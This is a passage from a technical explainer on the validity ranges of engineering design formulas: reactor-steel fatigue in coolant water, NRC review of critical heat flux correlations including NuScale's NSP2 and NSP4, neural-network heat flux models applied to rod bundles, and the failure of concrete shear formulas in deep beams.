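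Most of the damage happens while cracks are very short. In one low-alloy steel at 288 °C, a crack 0.1 mm deep took more than 3,000 cycles to form in air, about 450 in water with little dissolved oxygen, and 30 to 50 in water with a lot. Researchers have proposed two mechanisms. Stretching can break the protective oxide film, which exposes fresh metal to corrosion, and the corrosion can release hydrogen that enters the steel and helps it crack.

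The 2007 report, NUREG/CR-6909, combined tests from laboratories in the United States, Japan, Germany and France. It used about 1,400 tests for carbon and low-alloy steels alone, about 60% of them in water. Most of the specimens were smooth cylinders 5 to 9.5 millimetres in diameter, stretched and compressed by equal amounts. Argonne excluded notched specimens and tests with unequal cycles, and converted results that used other definitions of failure to the 25% drop. The analysis found that the most important variables were temperature, dissolved oxygen, strain rate, strain amplitude and, for carbon and low-alloy steels, sulphur content.

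Slow stretching does the most damage, so these experiments take a long time. At 0.001% per second, stretching a specimen from −0.4% to +0.4% strain takes 800 seconds. Five thousand such strokes take 46 days, not counting the return strokes.

A revision added many tests, most of them released by Japan in 2011. *Regulatory Guidance for Evaluating the Effects of Light Water Reactor Coolant Environments* (Stevens, 2014) reports that stainless steel results in water grew from 276 to 683, and batches of metal from 14 to 32. The extra batches matter because variation between batches cannot be measured from a single batch.

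Argonne also reconsidered the factor of 20. It ran 25,000 random simulations that combined the effects of material, size, surface finish and loading history. The factor needed to cover 95% of cases was 10.2 for carbon steel, 9.0 for low-alloy steel and 9.6 for stainless steel. The revision kept the factor of 12 chosen in 2007, for consistency. The NRC's method therefore reduces the old allowance and accounts for water separately.

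### The environmental factor

Designers measure fatigue damage with a usage factor. Each type of cycle uses a fraction of the component's life, equal to the number of expected cycles divided by the number the design curve allows. The usage factor is the sum of these fractions, and the code requires it to be no more than 1. If a pipe will go through 2,000 heating cycles and the curve allows 5,000, its usage factor is 0.4 and it passes.

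The environmental factor is

Fen = (life in air at room temperature)/(life in water at operating temperature).

The designer multiplies each fraction by the Fen for that type of cycle. With an Fen of 5, the usage in the example rises from 0.4 to 2.0, which is a predicted failure. The allowance falls to 1,000 cycles, and the pipe would exceed it halfway through its planned life. This does not mean that the pipe will burst, because "failure" here means a crack a few millimetres deep, and the design factors are meant to ensure that most components outlast the allowance.

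An Fen of 5 is realistic. The 2007 formula for stainless steel was

Fen = exp(0.734 − 0.281·T′·R′).

Between 150 and 325 °C, T′ = (T − 150)/175, where T is the temperature. For slow cycles, R′ = ln(R/0.4), where R is the strain rate in percent per second. At 300 °C and 0.01% per second, T′ is 0.86, R′ is −3.69 and Fen is 5.1.

The formula limits its temperature and strain rate terms. T′ stays at 1 above 325 °C and at zero below 150 °C, and the strain rate term also levels off at both ends. A value outside these limits therefore gives the same result as the nearest limit. Experiments are still needed to show whether the real effect levels off there too.

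The 2007 formula was plainly wrong when T′ or R′ was zero. Fen was still exp(0.734), or about 2.1, so the formula roughly halved the predicted life even in conditions where the water was supposed to have no effect. Users objected, and Chopra and Stevens removed the 0.734 constant in the revision.

With the revised formula for carbon and low-alloy steels, the factor by which reactor water reduces fatigue life can be as high as about 142, according to *INCEFA-SCALE Compendium* (Arrieta, Austin and colleagues, 2026), which presents the results of a European research project on fatigue in reactor water. A factor this high requires high temperature, high oxygen, high sulphur and very slow stretching together. It is about eight times the factor of 17 given in the report's own summary.

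### New plants and ageing plants

Regulators applied the new results differently to different reactors. A review completed in 1995 found that fatigue added very little to the risk of core damage and required no action during existing plants' 40-year design life. A second review, in 1999, concluded that plants seeking to run longer should account for reactor water. The NRC's draft *Guidelines for Evaluating the Effects of Light-Water Reactor Coolant Environments* (2014) explains that the supporting calculations had shown a possible increase in pipe leaks as plants aged.

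The argument for exempting the first 40 years was that the original calculations had been pessimistic about other things, such as stresses and loading rates. That may well have been true, but the argument relied on one error to offset another. The agency also found no cost-benefit case for imposing a new requirement on plants already running.

The NRC endorsed the Fen method for new reactors in 2007 and issued *Guidelines for Evaluating the Effects of Light-Water Reactor Water Environments* (2018) as the revised guide. The draft of the revision combined the advice for new reactors, licence renewals and plants whose licences already included the effect of water. Such guides are not legally binding, and an applicant can propose another method if it can justify it.

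Changing the ASME code took longer. In December 1999 the NRC asked ASME to include environmental effects in its fatigue rules. Fifteen years later, Stevens reported that the main code still had no acceptable rules for them. ASME had published two optional alternatives, called code cases, but the NRC had not endorsed either.

### Why plants have not cracked as predicted

The industry objected that real components were not failing as the laboratory results implied. *Evaluation of Fatigue Data Including Reactor Water Environmental Effects* (2001), from the power industry's research institute, EPRI, argued on these grounds against using the data to change the code. EPRI's *Environmentally Assisted Fatigue Gap Analysis and Roadmap for Future Research* (2012) repeated the argument after the NRC had acted. Kevin Mottershead, a researcher on the European project, said in Reuters Events' *Fatigue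 assessment studies aim to extend plant lifespans* that components "almost always, and often significantly" outlast the laboratory-based predictions.

Argonne replied in a report for the U.S. Department of Energy that recent data showed "conclusively" that reactor water significantly affects fatigue life. The 2007 NRC report also disputed that plants had been free of trouble. It listed fatigue failures in pipes, nozzles, valves and pumps, and linked cracking in feedwater nozzles and pipes to the combined action of strain and corrosion. In several cases, moving layers of hot and cold water in the same pipe had strained the metal. The original design calculations had not included this loading, so some of the failures came from the omitted load as well as from the water's effect on the steel.

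Tests on bent stainless steel pipes support the laboratory results more directly. In reactor water at 240 °C, fatigue life fell by a factor of 5.8 at a strain rate of 0.0005% per second and by a factor of 2.8 at 0.01% per second. The 2007 formula gives factors of roughly 5.5 and 3.5.

Both sides can be largely right. Operating experience tests the entire calculation, including the assumed loads, so an overestimate in one part can hide an effect in another. For example, if a designer assumes a strain amplitude of 0.4% when the true value is 0.3%, the newer air curve underestimates the life by a factor of 2.3, which would hide an Fen of about the same size. The scarcity of failures is therefore good evidence that the full procedure is conservative for typical plants, but weak evidence that water does no harm.

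EPRI proposed seven possible explanations and recommended testing three of them first. The first was that temperature and strain rate change during a real cycle, whereas most laboratory tests hold them constant. The second was that the methods for calculating Fen were inadequate, and the third was that designers assumed harsher cycles than plants experience. EPRI also considered a programme of material tests to cover realistic plant conditions properly, but judged that the full cost would probably be too high.

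Stevens compared the revised method with separate experiments. Its predictions for specimens were within a factor of 2 of the measured lives, which is about the normal scatter. Among the components tested, five of seven U-shaped pipe bends fell within the scatter and the other two lasted longer than predicted. Tests on a stepped pipe were inconclusive, partly because the NRC found problems in the stress analysis and did not pursue a corrected analysis.

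EPRI has since begun tests on realistic components with temperature changes like those in a plant. *Environmentally Assisted Fatigue Component Test Transient Benchmarking and Inspection Qualification* describes this work and notes that the existing formulas are based mainly on tests of small, simple specimens at constant temperature.

### Beyond ten million cycles

At the high-cycle end of the S-N curve, many fatigue tests stopped at about ten million cycles because going further took too long. A machine running at 50 cycles per second takes a little over two days to reach ten million cycles, but almost eight months to reach a billion. Engineers often assumed that a specimen that survived ten million cycles would last indefinitely at that stress.

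Ultrasonic testing machines vibrate a specimen about 20,000 times per second and can reach a billion cycles in 14 hours. In tests on high-strength steels, some specimens survived ten million cycles and broke later, often from cracks that began at tiny impurities inside the metal instead of at the surface. In 1999 the French researcher Claude Bathias argued that metals have no infinite fatigue life. In softer steels the fatigue strength often falls only slightly after ten million cycles, so an endurance limit can still be a useful approximation, though it is not a safe assumption for every metal.

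More data also lowered the strain amplitude limit in the stainless steel formula from 0.167% to 0.112%. At 0.15%, the original formula predicts an infinite average life, while the newer one predicts about 520,000 cycles. In this case the factor of 2 was large enough to cover the error, because half of 0.167% is about 0.084%, which is below the newer limit.

The 2007 NRC report proposed extending the design curves for carbon and low-alloy steels from one million cycles to 100 billion. At 50 cycles per second, a test of that length would take 63 years. According to the report, an endurance limit applies only when every cycle is the same size. An occasional large cycle can push a crack past the depth where it would have stopped, and cycles below the limit can then keep it growing.

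### What Eurocode 3 excludes

Eurocode 3 Part 1-9 is the European standard for fatigue in steel structures such as bridges and cranes. In the 2005 edition, the fatigue limit for direct stresses is the stress range at five million cycles on the fatigue curve. A structure passes the fatigue check if every stress cycle is below this limit. If some cycles exceed it, smaller cycles also count as damage, down to a cut-off at the curve's stress range for 100 million cycles.

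The standard is also more explicit than the original ASME curves about where it applies. It covers structures in normal atmospheric conditions, with adequate corrosion protection and regular maintenance. It excludes seawater corrosion and damage to the metal's internal structure from temperatures above 150 °C. These limits make it clear that the curves were not made for steel in reactor water at 300 °C.

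The Eurocode corrects for thickness instead of excluding thick plates. For certain welded details in plates thicker than 25 millimetres, the designer multiplies the fatigue strength by (25/t)^0.2, where t is the thickness in millimetres. This reduces the strength of a 50-millimetre plate to 87% of the uncorrected value. On the main part of the curve, life is inversely proportional to the cube of stress, so the plate's predicted life falls by about a third. Using the uncorrected curve for these thicker plates would therefore be unsafe, even in dry, cool conditions. A second generation of Eurocodes is due to replace the first by March 2028.

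### Reactor fatigue rules in 2026

In March 2026, Arrieta and colleagues still used the 2018 revision of NUREG/CR-6909 as their benchmark. ASME's optional rules now include one code case that uses Fen and another, from 2020, with alternative design curves. Much of the current research aims to make the rules less pessimistic. For example, tests have shown that a rough surface does less additional harm in pressurized water reactor water than in air. Counting the effects of roughness and water in full therefore exaggerates the damage, and correcting for this can reduce Fen by up to a factor of 3.

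The factor of 2 on stress is the next candidate for reduction, although the reasons for choosing 2 are poorly documented. Statistical studies suggest that 1.4 to 1.7 would be enough to cover scatter in the data. But the factor also has to cover the effect of the order in which large and small loads occur, so reducing it would be safe only if that effect did not need a larger allowance. The European project therefore tested varying loads. It used higher mean stresses than a civil plant would normally produce, because more realistic tests would have taken too long or exceeded the equipment's limits.

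Some corrections make the rules stricter. Arrieta and colleagues describe two errors in the original 1962 adjustment for mean stress. It assumes that metal behaves elastically at every strain amplitude, and so underestimates the mean stress. It also makes no correction once the stress amplitude exceeds the yield strength, even though some mean stress can remain. Both errors make the predicted life too long. Researchers proposed a replacement in 2025.

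## Boiling limits in nuclear reactors and how a regulator tests a range

The water in a reactor also limits how much power the fuel can safely produce. Engineers predict this limit with correlations, which the NRC has reviewed since its founding in 1975. Kaizer and colleagues used that experience to develop a method for testing these correlations and their ranges. The NRC published the method as a draft for comment, NUREG/KM-0013.

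### Critical heat flux

Reactor fuel sits inside thin metal tubes, called cladding, and water flowing past them carries the heat away. The heat flux is the number of watts passing through each square metre of cladding. As it rises, bubbles form on the cladding and remove heat very effectively. Above the critical heat flux, the liquid no longer cools the cladding properly. In a pressurized water reactor, where most of the coolant stays liquid, this happens when bubbles crowd together at the cladding and vapour begins to cover it. In a boiling water reactor, it happens when the thin film of water on the fuel rod dries out.

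The fuel keeps producing heat at the same rate, so the cladding gets hotter until the heat can escape. The temperature difference between the cladding and the coolant is the heat flux divided by the heat transfer coefficient. At a heat flux of a million watts per square metre, a drop in the coefficient from 50,000 to 2,000 W/m²·K raises the difference from 20 °C to 500 °C. The cladding may then weaken or melt, which the NRC counts as fuel damage. Designers must show that this will not happen in normal operation or during the upsets a plant can expect in its lifetime. The NRC accepts a calculated margin to the critical heat flux as one way to show this.

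### Why the formulas are still fitted

Kaizer and colleagues know of no complete first-principles explanation of the boiling crisis. They consider the version in pressurized water reactors the harder one to explain, because it depends strongly on turbulence and involves processes at several length scales. Formulas for these reactors typically use the pressure, the mass flux (kilograms of coolant flowing through each square metre per second), the quality (roughly, the fraction of the coolant's mass that is steam) and a diameter that describes the gap between the rods.

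The metal grids that hold the fuel rods apart also affect the boiling crisis, because they stir the water flowing through them. The crisis usually occurs just below a grid, where the turbulence from the previous grid has died down. A formula fitted to one fuel design may therefore be wrong for another with different grids. Laboratories test a small bundle of electrically heated rods that copies the design. They hold the pressure, flow and inlet temperature steady and raise the power until a rod's temperature jumps.

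Without a theory, the NRC gives a formula little credit for its mathematical form. A developer could in principle guess the coefficients, as long as measurements then established the size of the error. The agency has most often accepted formulas whose developers fitted them to 70 or 80% of the data and used the rest for validation. Developers can also use cross-validation, refitting the formula several times and holding back a different part of the data each time. Kaizer and colleagues estimate that reusing the fitting data for validation makes a difference of 2 to 3% even for well-made formulas.

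For a pressurized water reactor, the formula's inputs come from a computer program that simulates the flow between the rods. If an engineer changes the program's equation for turbulent mixing, the program calculates a different local flow and quality for the same plant conditions. The NRC therefore treats the program and its settings as part of the formula. A company that changes either generally has to recalculate the validation errors.

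### A box around a jelly bean

The minimum and maximum values of two inputs define a rectangle, and those of three inputs define a box. With six inputs, the box has six dimensions, and a computer can check whether a point lies inside it with twelve comparisons. Kaizer and colleagues call this box the application domain.

A point can be inside both limits of a two-input formula and still be far from any test. Suppose a laboratory tests pressures from 5 to 15 megapascals and raises the mass flux with the pressure, from about 1,000 at 5 megapascals to 2,000 at 10 and 3,000 at 15, give or take 250. The stated limits are then 5 to 15 for pressure and 750 to 3,250 for mass flux. On a plot of the two inputs, these limits form a rectangle, and the tests cover a diagonal band that fills a fifth of it. A reactor running at 5 megapascals with a mass flux of 3,000 meets both limits, but no test at that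 pressure had a mass flux above 1,250.

This problem usually gets worse with more inputs. A circle that touches all four sides of a square fills 79% of it, while a ball that touches every side of a six-dimensional cube fills only 8%. Data can therefore reach the printed limits of every input and still leave out most of the combinations within those limits.

Plants also operate in only part of the box, because their pressure, flow and temperature change together. The combinations that occur form a smaller, more irregular region called the expected domain, whose shape one engineer described as a "hyper-jelly bean". Such a shape is difficult to define in six dimensions, so the range remains a box and the reviewer has to check that test data cover the expected domain.

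Kaizer and colleagues divide the space into six kinds of region.

| Region | Where the data are | How reviewers treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Well covered | Inside it and all around it | The formula can be used |
| Local hole | Around it, with few or none inside | Usually accepted if the hole is small |
| Edge | Only partly around it | Accepted near the data; farther out it needs another justification |
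| Isolated, with known behaviour | Far away | Accepted if the formula is known to be safe there |
| Isolated, with unknown behaviour | Far away | The formula should not be used |
| Outside the box | Beyond a printed limit | The program flags the result |

Very low flow is an example of an isolated region with known behaviour. Developers often make a formula predict a critical heat flux of zero when the flow is zero. Still water can remove a good deal of heat by boiling, so the prediction is far too low and therefore safe.

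An isolated region with unknown behaviour is more dangerous, because the formula might give either a reasonable answer or a negative heat flux there. The formula's developers tend to know where these regions are, but a new user has only the printed limits, and the program checks only those limits.

### Looking for holes

Reviewers once checked the data for each input separately. The diagonal band above would pass that check, because it includes tests at every pressure and every flow. The NRC now usually expects a plot for each pair of inputs, showing the test points and the conditions expected in the plant. A plot of pressure against flow would show the empty corners. A formula with N inputs needs N(N − 1)/2 plots, so six inputs need 15.

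Plots of two inputs can still hide a gap that involves three. Suppose a laboratory tests a formula with pressure, flow and quality all low, and then with each pair of them high and the third low. Every plot of two inputs then has data in all four corners, but the laboratory has not tested the formula with all three high or with only one high. Kaizer and colleagues suggest three-dimensional plots on a computer, with colour to show a fourth input. In 2019 they knew of no method for judging coverage in all the dimensions at once. Reviewers had no fixed rule for how dense the data should be, and compared the density with that of formulas they had already approved.

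A region with sparse data needs no further justification if it is outside the expected domain. If the region is inside the domain, the applicant can show that the formula is conservative there, that the fuel cannot operate there, or that the data there are not really sparse. Otherwise, the applicant can add an extra penalty to the formula's results in that region. Reviewers dislike large penalties because their size is usually a judgment with little evidence behind it.

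### Four ways to enforce the limits

A range protects a plant only if somebody notices when a calculation leaves it. Kaizer and colleagues list four levels of enforcement:

1. The program checks nothing, and an analyst looks through the results for violations.
2. The program prints a warning and keeps running.
3. The program marks an error and keeps running.
4. The program marks an error and stops.

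The NRC has most often accepted the third and fourth levels. The first relies on a person to notice violations, and Kaizer and colleagues advise against it for more than a few simulations. If the code only gives a warning, a user may not realize how serious the violation is. Bell's heat transfer library would be at the first level because it does not check its limits. Even the fourth level only stops calculations that leave the stated range, and does not address regions within that range that have no data.

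### From scatter to a safety limit

The formula's errors determine how much margin a pressurized water reactor needs. For each validation test, the engineer divides the measured critical heat flux by the predicted one. A ratio below 1 is unsafe because the boiling crisis occurred at a lower heat flux than the formula predicted.

The aim is a 95% probability, at 95% confidence, that the hottest rod will avoid the crisis. If the ratios follow a normal distribution, the engineer calculates

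L = m − k·s,

where m is the mean ratio and s is the standard deviation. If m and s were known exactly, k would be 1.645, because 95% of a normal distribution lies above that point. But they are estimates from a limited number of tests, and an unlucky sample could make the formula look better than it is. The statistician Owen's tables give a larger k, chosen so that the method errs on the safe side in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the whole test series.

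For 100 tests, k is 1.927. With a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.07,

L = 1.0 − 1.927 × 0.07 = 0.865.

The reciprocal is 1.156, which rounds up to 1.16, so the predicted critical heat flux must be at least 1.16 times the actual heat flux. Where the formula predicts 2.0 megawatts per square metre, the fuel may produce no more than about 1.72. With the same scatter, the limit would be about 1.20 with only 20 tests, where k is 2.396, and about 1.13 with unlimited data.

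If the ratios are not normally distributed, engineers can use a method by Wilks that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Its simplest form uses the lowest ratio from 59 tests. The chance that all 59 ratios belong to the highest 95% of the population is 0.95^59, or just under 5%, so engineers can be slightly more than 95% confident that at least 95% of the population lies above the lowest ratio.

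Both methods assume that the formula's error is distributed the same way throughout the domain. Suppose 5 of 100 tests came from a corner of the domain where the mean ratio was 0.90, the other 95 had a mean of 1.0, and the scatter was 0.07 in both groups. Pooling all the tests gives a limit of about 1.17, barely higher than before. But a rod operating exactly at that limit would have about a 25% chance of reaching the crisis in the corner and about a 2% chance elsewhere, so the formula would still meet the 95% target on average.

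Reviewers can split the data into groups, for example by how the heat is distributed along the rod, and test whether the groups have the same mean and scatter. If they do not, the worst group sets the limit. Testing more groups makes false alarms more likely. A test at the usual 5% significance level has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, so across 14 independent tests the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%.

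### The error Kaizer planted

The traditional check for an unsafe region was to plot the errors against each input in turn and look for a trend. In 2015 Kaizer deliberately put an unsafe region into a critical heat flux formula to test the methods then in use, and they failed to find it. Kaizer then proposed a method that examines several inputs together, and it found the region.

The old plots can miss a region where the formula is unsafe. Suppose 1,000 tests are spread evenly over pressure, flow and quality, and the formula is unsafe only where all three are in the lowest fifth of their ranges. That corner contains 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 of the tests, or 8. In a plot of error against pressure, those 8 are mixed in with the 200 tests at low pressure and look like random error. In a three-dimensional plot, they all appear in the same corner.

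Kaizer's method combines a visual search with a statistical test. For instance, a reviewer can colour the lowest 5% of the ratios red and look for clusters. If red points were scattered at random, a given group of 8 tests would contain 4 or more of them about once in 2,700 times. Such a cluster is somewhat weaker evidence than a 1-in-2,700 result would normally be, because a reviewer who searches the whole plot has many chances to find one.

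The method handles three inputs at a time, so reviewers usually choose the three most important. Kaizer and colleagues report that recent reviews used this type of check and found several unsafe subregions that needed more analysis or testing. A check that finds no unsafe subregions does not prove that none exist, because proof would take a very large number of tests.

### The NuScale review

One of these reviews concerned a small reactor designed by the American company NuScale. The reactor circulates its water by natural convection instead of pumps, so the flow past the fuel is much slower than in a conventional plant. NuScale needed a formula for these conditions, and in October 2016 it submitted one called NSP2. NuScale Power (2018) published the approved version together with the NRC's evaluation and some of the correspondence.

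NuScale had built NSP2 by fitting a base formula to tests of a preliminary fuel design at Stern Laboratories in Canada, then multiplying the result by a correction factor derived from older tests of another design at the KATHY test loop in Germany. It validated NSP2 on four newer sets of KATHY tests, using bundles that copied the geometry of the intended fuel but had 5 rows of 5 rods instead of 17 rows of 17. Earlier experiments had shown that 5 by 5 was large enough to keep the test section's walls from distorting the result.

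Separating the fitting data from the validation data was good practice. On average, NSP2 underpredicted the critical heat flux, which is safe, but its accuracy varied across the domain. The NRC staff attributed this variation to the correction factor, because the base formula did not show the same pattern.

In June 2017 the staff audited the calculations at NuScale's office in Maryland. They found that the margin was reduced in part of NuScale's proposed range, at low flow and high quality. They doubted that the proposed limit of 1.17 was high enough there and asked the company how it would deal with the problem.

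In September, NuScale proposed removing the subregion, where NSP2 was weakest, from the formula's range instead of raising the limit. It plotted the points with the least margin and showed that the cluster disappeared in the smaller range. The staff accepted the proposal, and NuScale kept the limit of 1.17 for the rest of the range.

The staff had also asked for plots of pressure, flow and quality showing where the plant would operate. The data were dense for pressure and flow, but most of the measured qualities were outside the expected domain. This is partly unavoidable, because the tests force the fuel into a boiling crisis and the plant is designed to avoid one. The staff reasoned that if the reactor's power rose far enough to threaten the margin, the extra heat would raise the quality into the region with data. By this reasoning, the tests need to cover both normal operating conditions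 and those in which the fuel would fail.

Two months later, NuScale reported an error in the calculated conditions for one of the four sets of validation tests. It revised the range plots and the search for clusters, and found that the lowest 5% of the ratios were not concentrated in one subregion. NuScale withheld the test data and these plots as trade secrets, so an outside engineer cannot repeat the check or determine how much the error contributed to the original cluster.

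The revised submission included a second formula, NSP4, which NuScale had fitted directly to tests of the intended fuel. NSP4's unsafe points were also at low flow and high quality, and three of them were close together. This time the staff let NuScale keep that region. The company had divided the data by flow and quality before setting the limit, so the worst group had already raised the limit to 1.21. Calculations also showed that the plant was not expected to enter that region, even in abnormal conditions.

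The NRC approved both formulas in August 2018. It required NuScale to calculate the flow by the same method as in the validation, and never to let the adjustment for uneven heating along the rod increase the predicted critical heat flux. It accepted the printed tables, and the company's statement that it sought approval only within them, as the means of keeping the formulas within their ranges.

### How a range grows

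The approved range for NSP4 covers pressures of 500 to 2,300 pounds per square inch (3.4 to 15.9 megapascals) and mass fluxes of about 150 to 860 kilograms per square metre per second. NuScale used a statistical method to find limits that covered the data at the 95/95 level, rather than taking the highest and lowest values it had tested, so less of the range depends on a few extreme tests.

The steam quality must be below 95%, but it has no lower limit. NuScale Power justified the lack of a lower limit on the grounds that the formula's trends remain "reasonable and predictable" at low quality. The argument is plausible because coolant with little steam is farther from a boiling crisis. But it extends the range by reasoning about a trend instead of by testing, so a reviewer has to judge whether the trend can be trusted.

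Companies can also ask the NRC to extend a formula it has already approved. The agency's list of reviewed formulas includes ABB-NV, dated 2004, and an extended version dated 2008. The NRC's *Publication of Appendix A to BAW-10241(P)(A), Revision 1* (2020) records an extension of the ranges of BHTP, another formula on the list.

Sometimes a separate formula is better than a wider range. A break in a pressurized water reactor's main steam line can lower the pressure far below normal, and analysts often use a low-pressure formula for this accident.

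### Machine-learned models outside their training data

Since the NRC released a database of nearly 25,000 critical heat flux measurements in 2019, researchers have trained many neural networks to predict critical heat flux. These networks are also correlations as this report uses the term, with far more fitted constants. All the tests in the database used single, evenly heated tubes with water flowing upwards, but reactor fuel consists of bundles of unevenly heated rods, with water mixing between neighbouring channels.

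The models have nevertheless begun to appear in engineering software. *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* (2025) covers their use in CTF, a program that simulates the flow between fuel rods. In *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models in the CTF Subchannel*, Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues (2026) tested the six learned models in CTF, without retraining them, on 4,863 rod bundle experiments.

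The team first measured how well the tube data covered the new conditions. For 67% of the bundle experiments, every input was within the range of the training data. A stricter check uses the convex hull, the shape formed by wrapping tightly around all the data points. Only 49% of the experiments were inside the hull for the models with four inputs, and 36% for those that also used the heated length. These figures may be slightly low, because the team built the hull from a subset of the tube data. However, any gap in the middle of the data is inside the hull and so counts as covered.

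The team also measured the distance from each bundle experiment to the nearest tube measurement, after putting all the inputs on a common scale. For the four-input models, the median distance was 0.69, compared with 0.024 between neighbouring tube measurements. Both the hull and the distances account for all the inputs at once, which Kaizer and colleagues had wanted to do in 2019.

Most of the difference came from the diameter. In a third of the bundle experiments it was larger than in any of the tubes, which explains every case outside the simple limits. For a tube, the input is the actual inner diameter, but for a bundle it is a calculated measure of the space between heated rods. A value well within the limits can therefore still describe a channel of a different shape.

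Three of the models predict the critical heat flux from local conditions alone, and three also use the heated length. In each group, one network makes the whole prediction and the other two correct an older method, either Bowring's 1972 formula or a 2006 lookup table. The accompanying table gives the median errors. The learned models' tube results are averaged over 20 training runs.

| Method | Error in tubes | Error in rod bundles |
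|---|---|---|
| Bowring's formula | 32.5% | 36.9% |
| Lookup table | 11.9% | 23.5% |
| Network alone, local | 7.6% | 20.2% |
| Network correcting Bowring, local | 7.7% | 28.7% |
| Network correcting the table, local | 6.9% | 15.5% |
| Network alone, with length | 5.4% | 18.3% |
| Network correcting Bowring, with length | 5.5% | 20.6% |
| Network correcting the table, with length | 5.1% | 21.8% |

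Five of the six learned models had lower median errors in bundles than any of the three older methods tested. The third older method, a 1967 formula called W-3, had a median error of 24.5%. The learned models therefore remained useful outside their training data, and an engineer choosing among these methods would do well to pick one of them. But their median errors were 2.2 to 4.3 times as large in bundles as in tubes. For the best model in bundles, the share of predictions wrong by more than 25% rose from 12% to 29%. A safety limit based on the tube errors would have been much too low to cover that scatter, although every method tended to underpredict the critical heat flux, which is the safe direction.

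The tube results were also a poor guide to which model would do best in bundles. The network that corrected the lookup table and used the heated length was the most accurate in tubes but fifth of the nine methods in bundles. The local models did not do better when the heating was uneven, although the team had expected them to because the heated length gives little information about where along the rod the heat is.

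The learned models do not account for all of the extra error, since the lookup table's error also doubled and every method depended on local conditions that CTF calculated. In one bundle, changing only the assumed rate of turbulent mixing changed the calculated margin to the crisis by more than 45%. Furlong and colleagues used the same flow calculation for all nine methods, so the comparison is fair, but it does not show how accurate any method would be with perfect inputs.

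CTF also failed to reach a solution for 72 experiments, which the team left out. Most of the failures were at mass fluxes below 500, where about a quarter of the calculations failed. The results are therefore least informative at low flow, where the NRC found the weakness in NSP2 and where a reactor like NuScale's would operate. Furlong and colleagues suggest retraining the networks on some of the bundle data, which would show whether they can learn the effect of the new diameter.

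## Shear in deep concrete beams and a code formula without a size limit

Most concrete buildings in the United States follow ACI 318, a design code from the American Concrete Institute. From 1963 to 2019, its basic formula for shear strength had no stated limit on depth. The beams tested to develop the formula averaged about a foot deep, but engineers could apply it to foundation slabs more than ten feet thick. For a slab that thick, the formula can overestimate shear strength by a factor of three.

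### How a beam fails in shear

A loaded beam sags, which stretches its lower side. Concrete is weak in tension, so builders place steel bars lengthwise near the bottom. Fine vertical cracks still form there under ordinary loads, and the bars keep them narrow.

Shear is the force that tends to slide one part of the beam vertically past the next. Where it is large, the vertical cracks bend diagonally towards the load. Stirrups are vertical steel bars or loops that cross these diagonal cracks and hold the two sides together. A beam without stirrups depends on the concrete alone and can fail soon after a diagonal crack opens.

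The old ACI formula for the shear force that the concrete can carry is

V = 2·√f′c·b·d.

V is in pounds, f′c is the compressive strength of the concrete in pounds per square inch (psi), and b is the width of the beam in inches. The effective depth d is the distance from the compressed face to the centre of the main steel. For 4,000 psi concrete, the formula gives a shear stress of 126 psi at failure, whatever the size of the beam. By the formula, a beam 12 inches wide with an effective depth of 20 inches can carry 30,400 pounds, and one twice as deep can carry twice as much.

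### The Wilkins Air Force Depot

On August 17, 1955, about 4,000 square feet of roof collapsed at the Wilkins Air Force Depot in Shelby, Ohio. According to a case history from UNC Charlotte, the roof was carrying only its own weight. Severe cracks had appeared two weeks earlier, and temporary props were already supporting the damaged girder. The girder broke along a surface that crossed no stirrups.

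The girders were about 36 inches deep and failed at a shear stress of roughly 70 psi. The code at the time allowed 90 psi for 3,000 psi concrete, a figure that was supposed to include a safety margin.

Investigators attributed much of the missing strength to restrained shortening. Concrete shortens as it dries and cools, but some of the warehouse's expansion joints, made of steel plates meant to slide over each other, had locked. A 400-foot length of girder then behaved as a single piece and was pulled into tension because it could not shorten freely. Warehouses built to the same plans survived where the joints worked. Elstner and Hognestad (1957), in *Laboratory Investigation of Rigid Frame Failure*, reproduced the diagonal cracking and concluded that shear from the roof's weight had combined with this tension. Their model beams, about 12 inches deep, carried a shear stress of roughly 150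 psi without tension and about half that with it.

Tension explains why some warehouses fell and others did not, but depth probably mattered too. *Shear Behaviour of Thick Slabs* (Collins, Quach and Bentz, 2020) lists a Toronto beam with an effective depth of 36 inches that failed at 100 psi with no added tension. Its concrete had a strength of about 5,400 psi. Scaling the failure stress by the square root of the concrete strength gives about 75 psi for 3,000 psi concrete, so the Wilkins girders may have been close to failure before the joints locked, which tests on models a third as deep could not have shown.

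A second warehouse roof partly collapsed in 1956 at Robins Air Force Base in Georgia. Its girders followed a revised design with extra top bars and a few stirrups. The Air Force then strengthened its existing warehouses with steel straps around the girders, and ACI tightened its shear rules. Anderson (1957), in *Rigid Frame Failures*, wrote that the way concrete members transfer shear was "not fully understood".

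### The tests behind the 1963 formula

A joint committee of ACI and the American Society of Civil Engineers published a new method in 1962, and the code adopted it the next year. The committee had ten years of research and a large collection of tests, but according to Collins and colleagues the average effective depth of the specimens was only 13 inches. Its full equation was

V = (1.9·√f′c + 2500·ρ·V′d/M)·b·d,

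where ρ is the area of the main steel divided by b·d, and V′ and M are the shear force and bending moment at the section being checked. The second term is small in lightly reinforced members, which is why engineers commonly used the simpler 2·√f′c.

The committee did allow for scatter. *What We Can and Cannot Learn from a Single Shear Test* (Xu, Dönmez et al., 2023) points out that the simple formula lies near the lower edge of the test results, about 65% below their mean. This gives the code a hidden safety margin on top of its explicit safety factors. However, the mean comes from a varied collection of beams, many with much more steel than a foundation slab. In the Toronto tests, lightly reinforced beams of ordinary concrete less than 18 inches deep failed at 0.93 to 1.20 times the strength the code predicted, so they had almost none of the hidden margin to lose as depth increased.

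Later editions required a minimum amount of stirrups in most beams but exempted slabs and footings. Builders traditionally make foundation slabs thick enough to need no stirrups, so the members most likely to lack them are often the deepest. The foundation of the 73-storey Wilshire Grand Center in Los Angeles is 17 feet 9 inches thick. Its designers allowed for the effect of size, although the 2014 code did not.

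Large tests are still rare because the specimens are heavy and expensive. Only 10% of shear tests have used an effective depth above 24 inches, and 4% above 39 inches. A formula fitted to all the results is therefore fitted mainly to small beams. Girotto, Araújo and colleagues (2026) add in *Size Effect of Slender and Thick Reinforced Concrete Members Without Transverse Reinforcement* that most codes do not disclose the data used to calibrate or check their formulas, so designers may not know what range the data cover.

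### Evidence that deep beams are weaker

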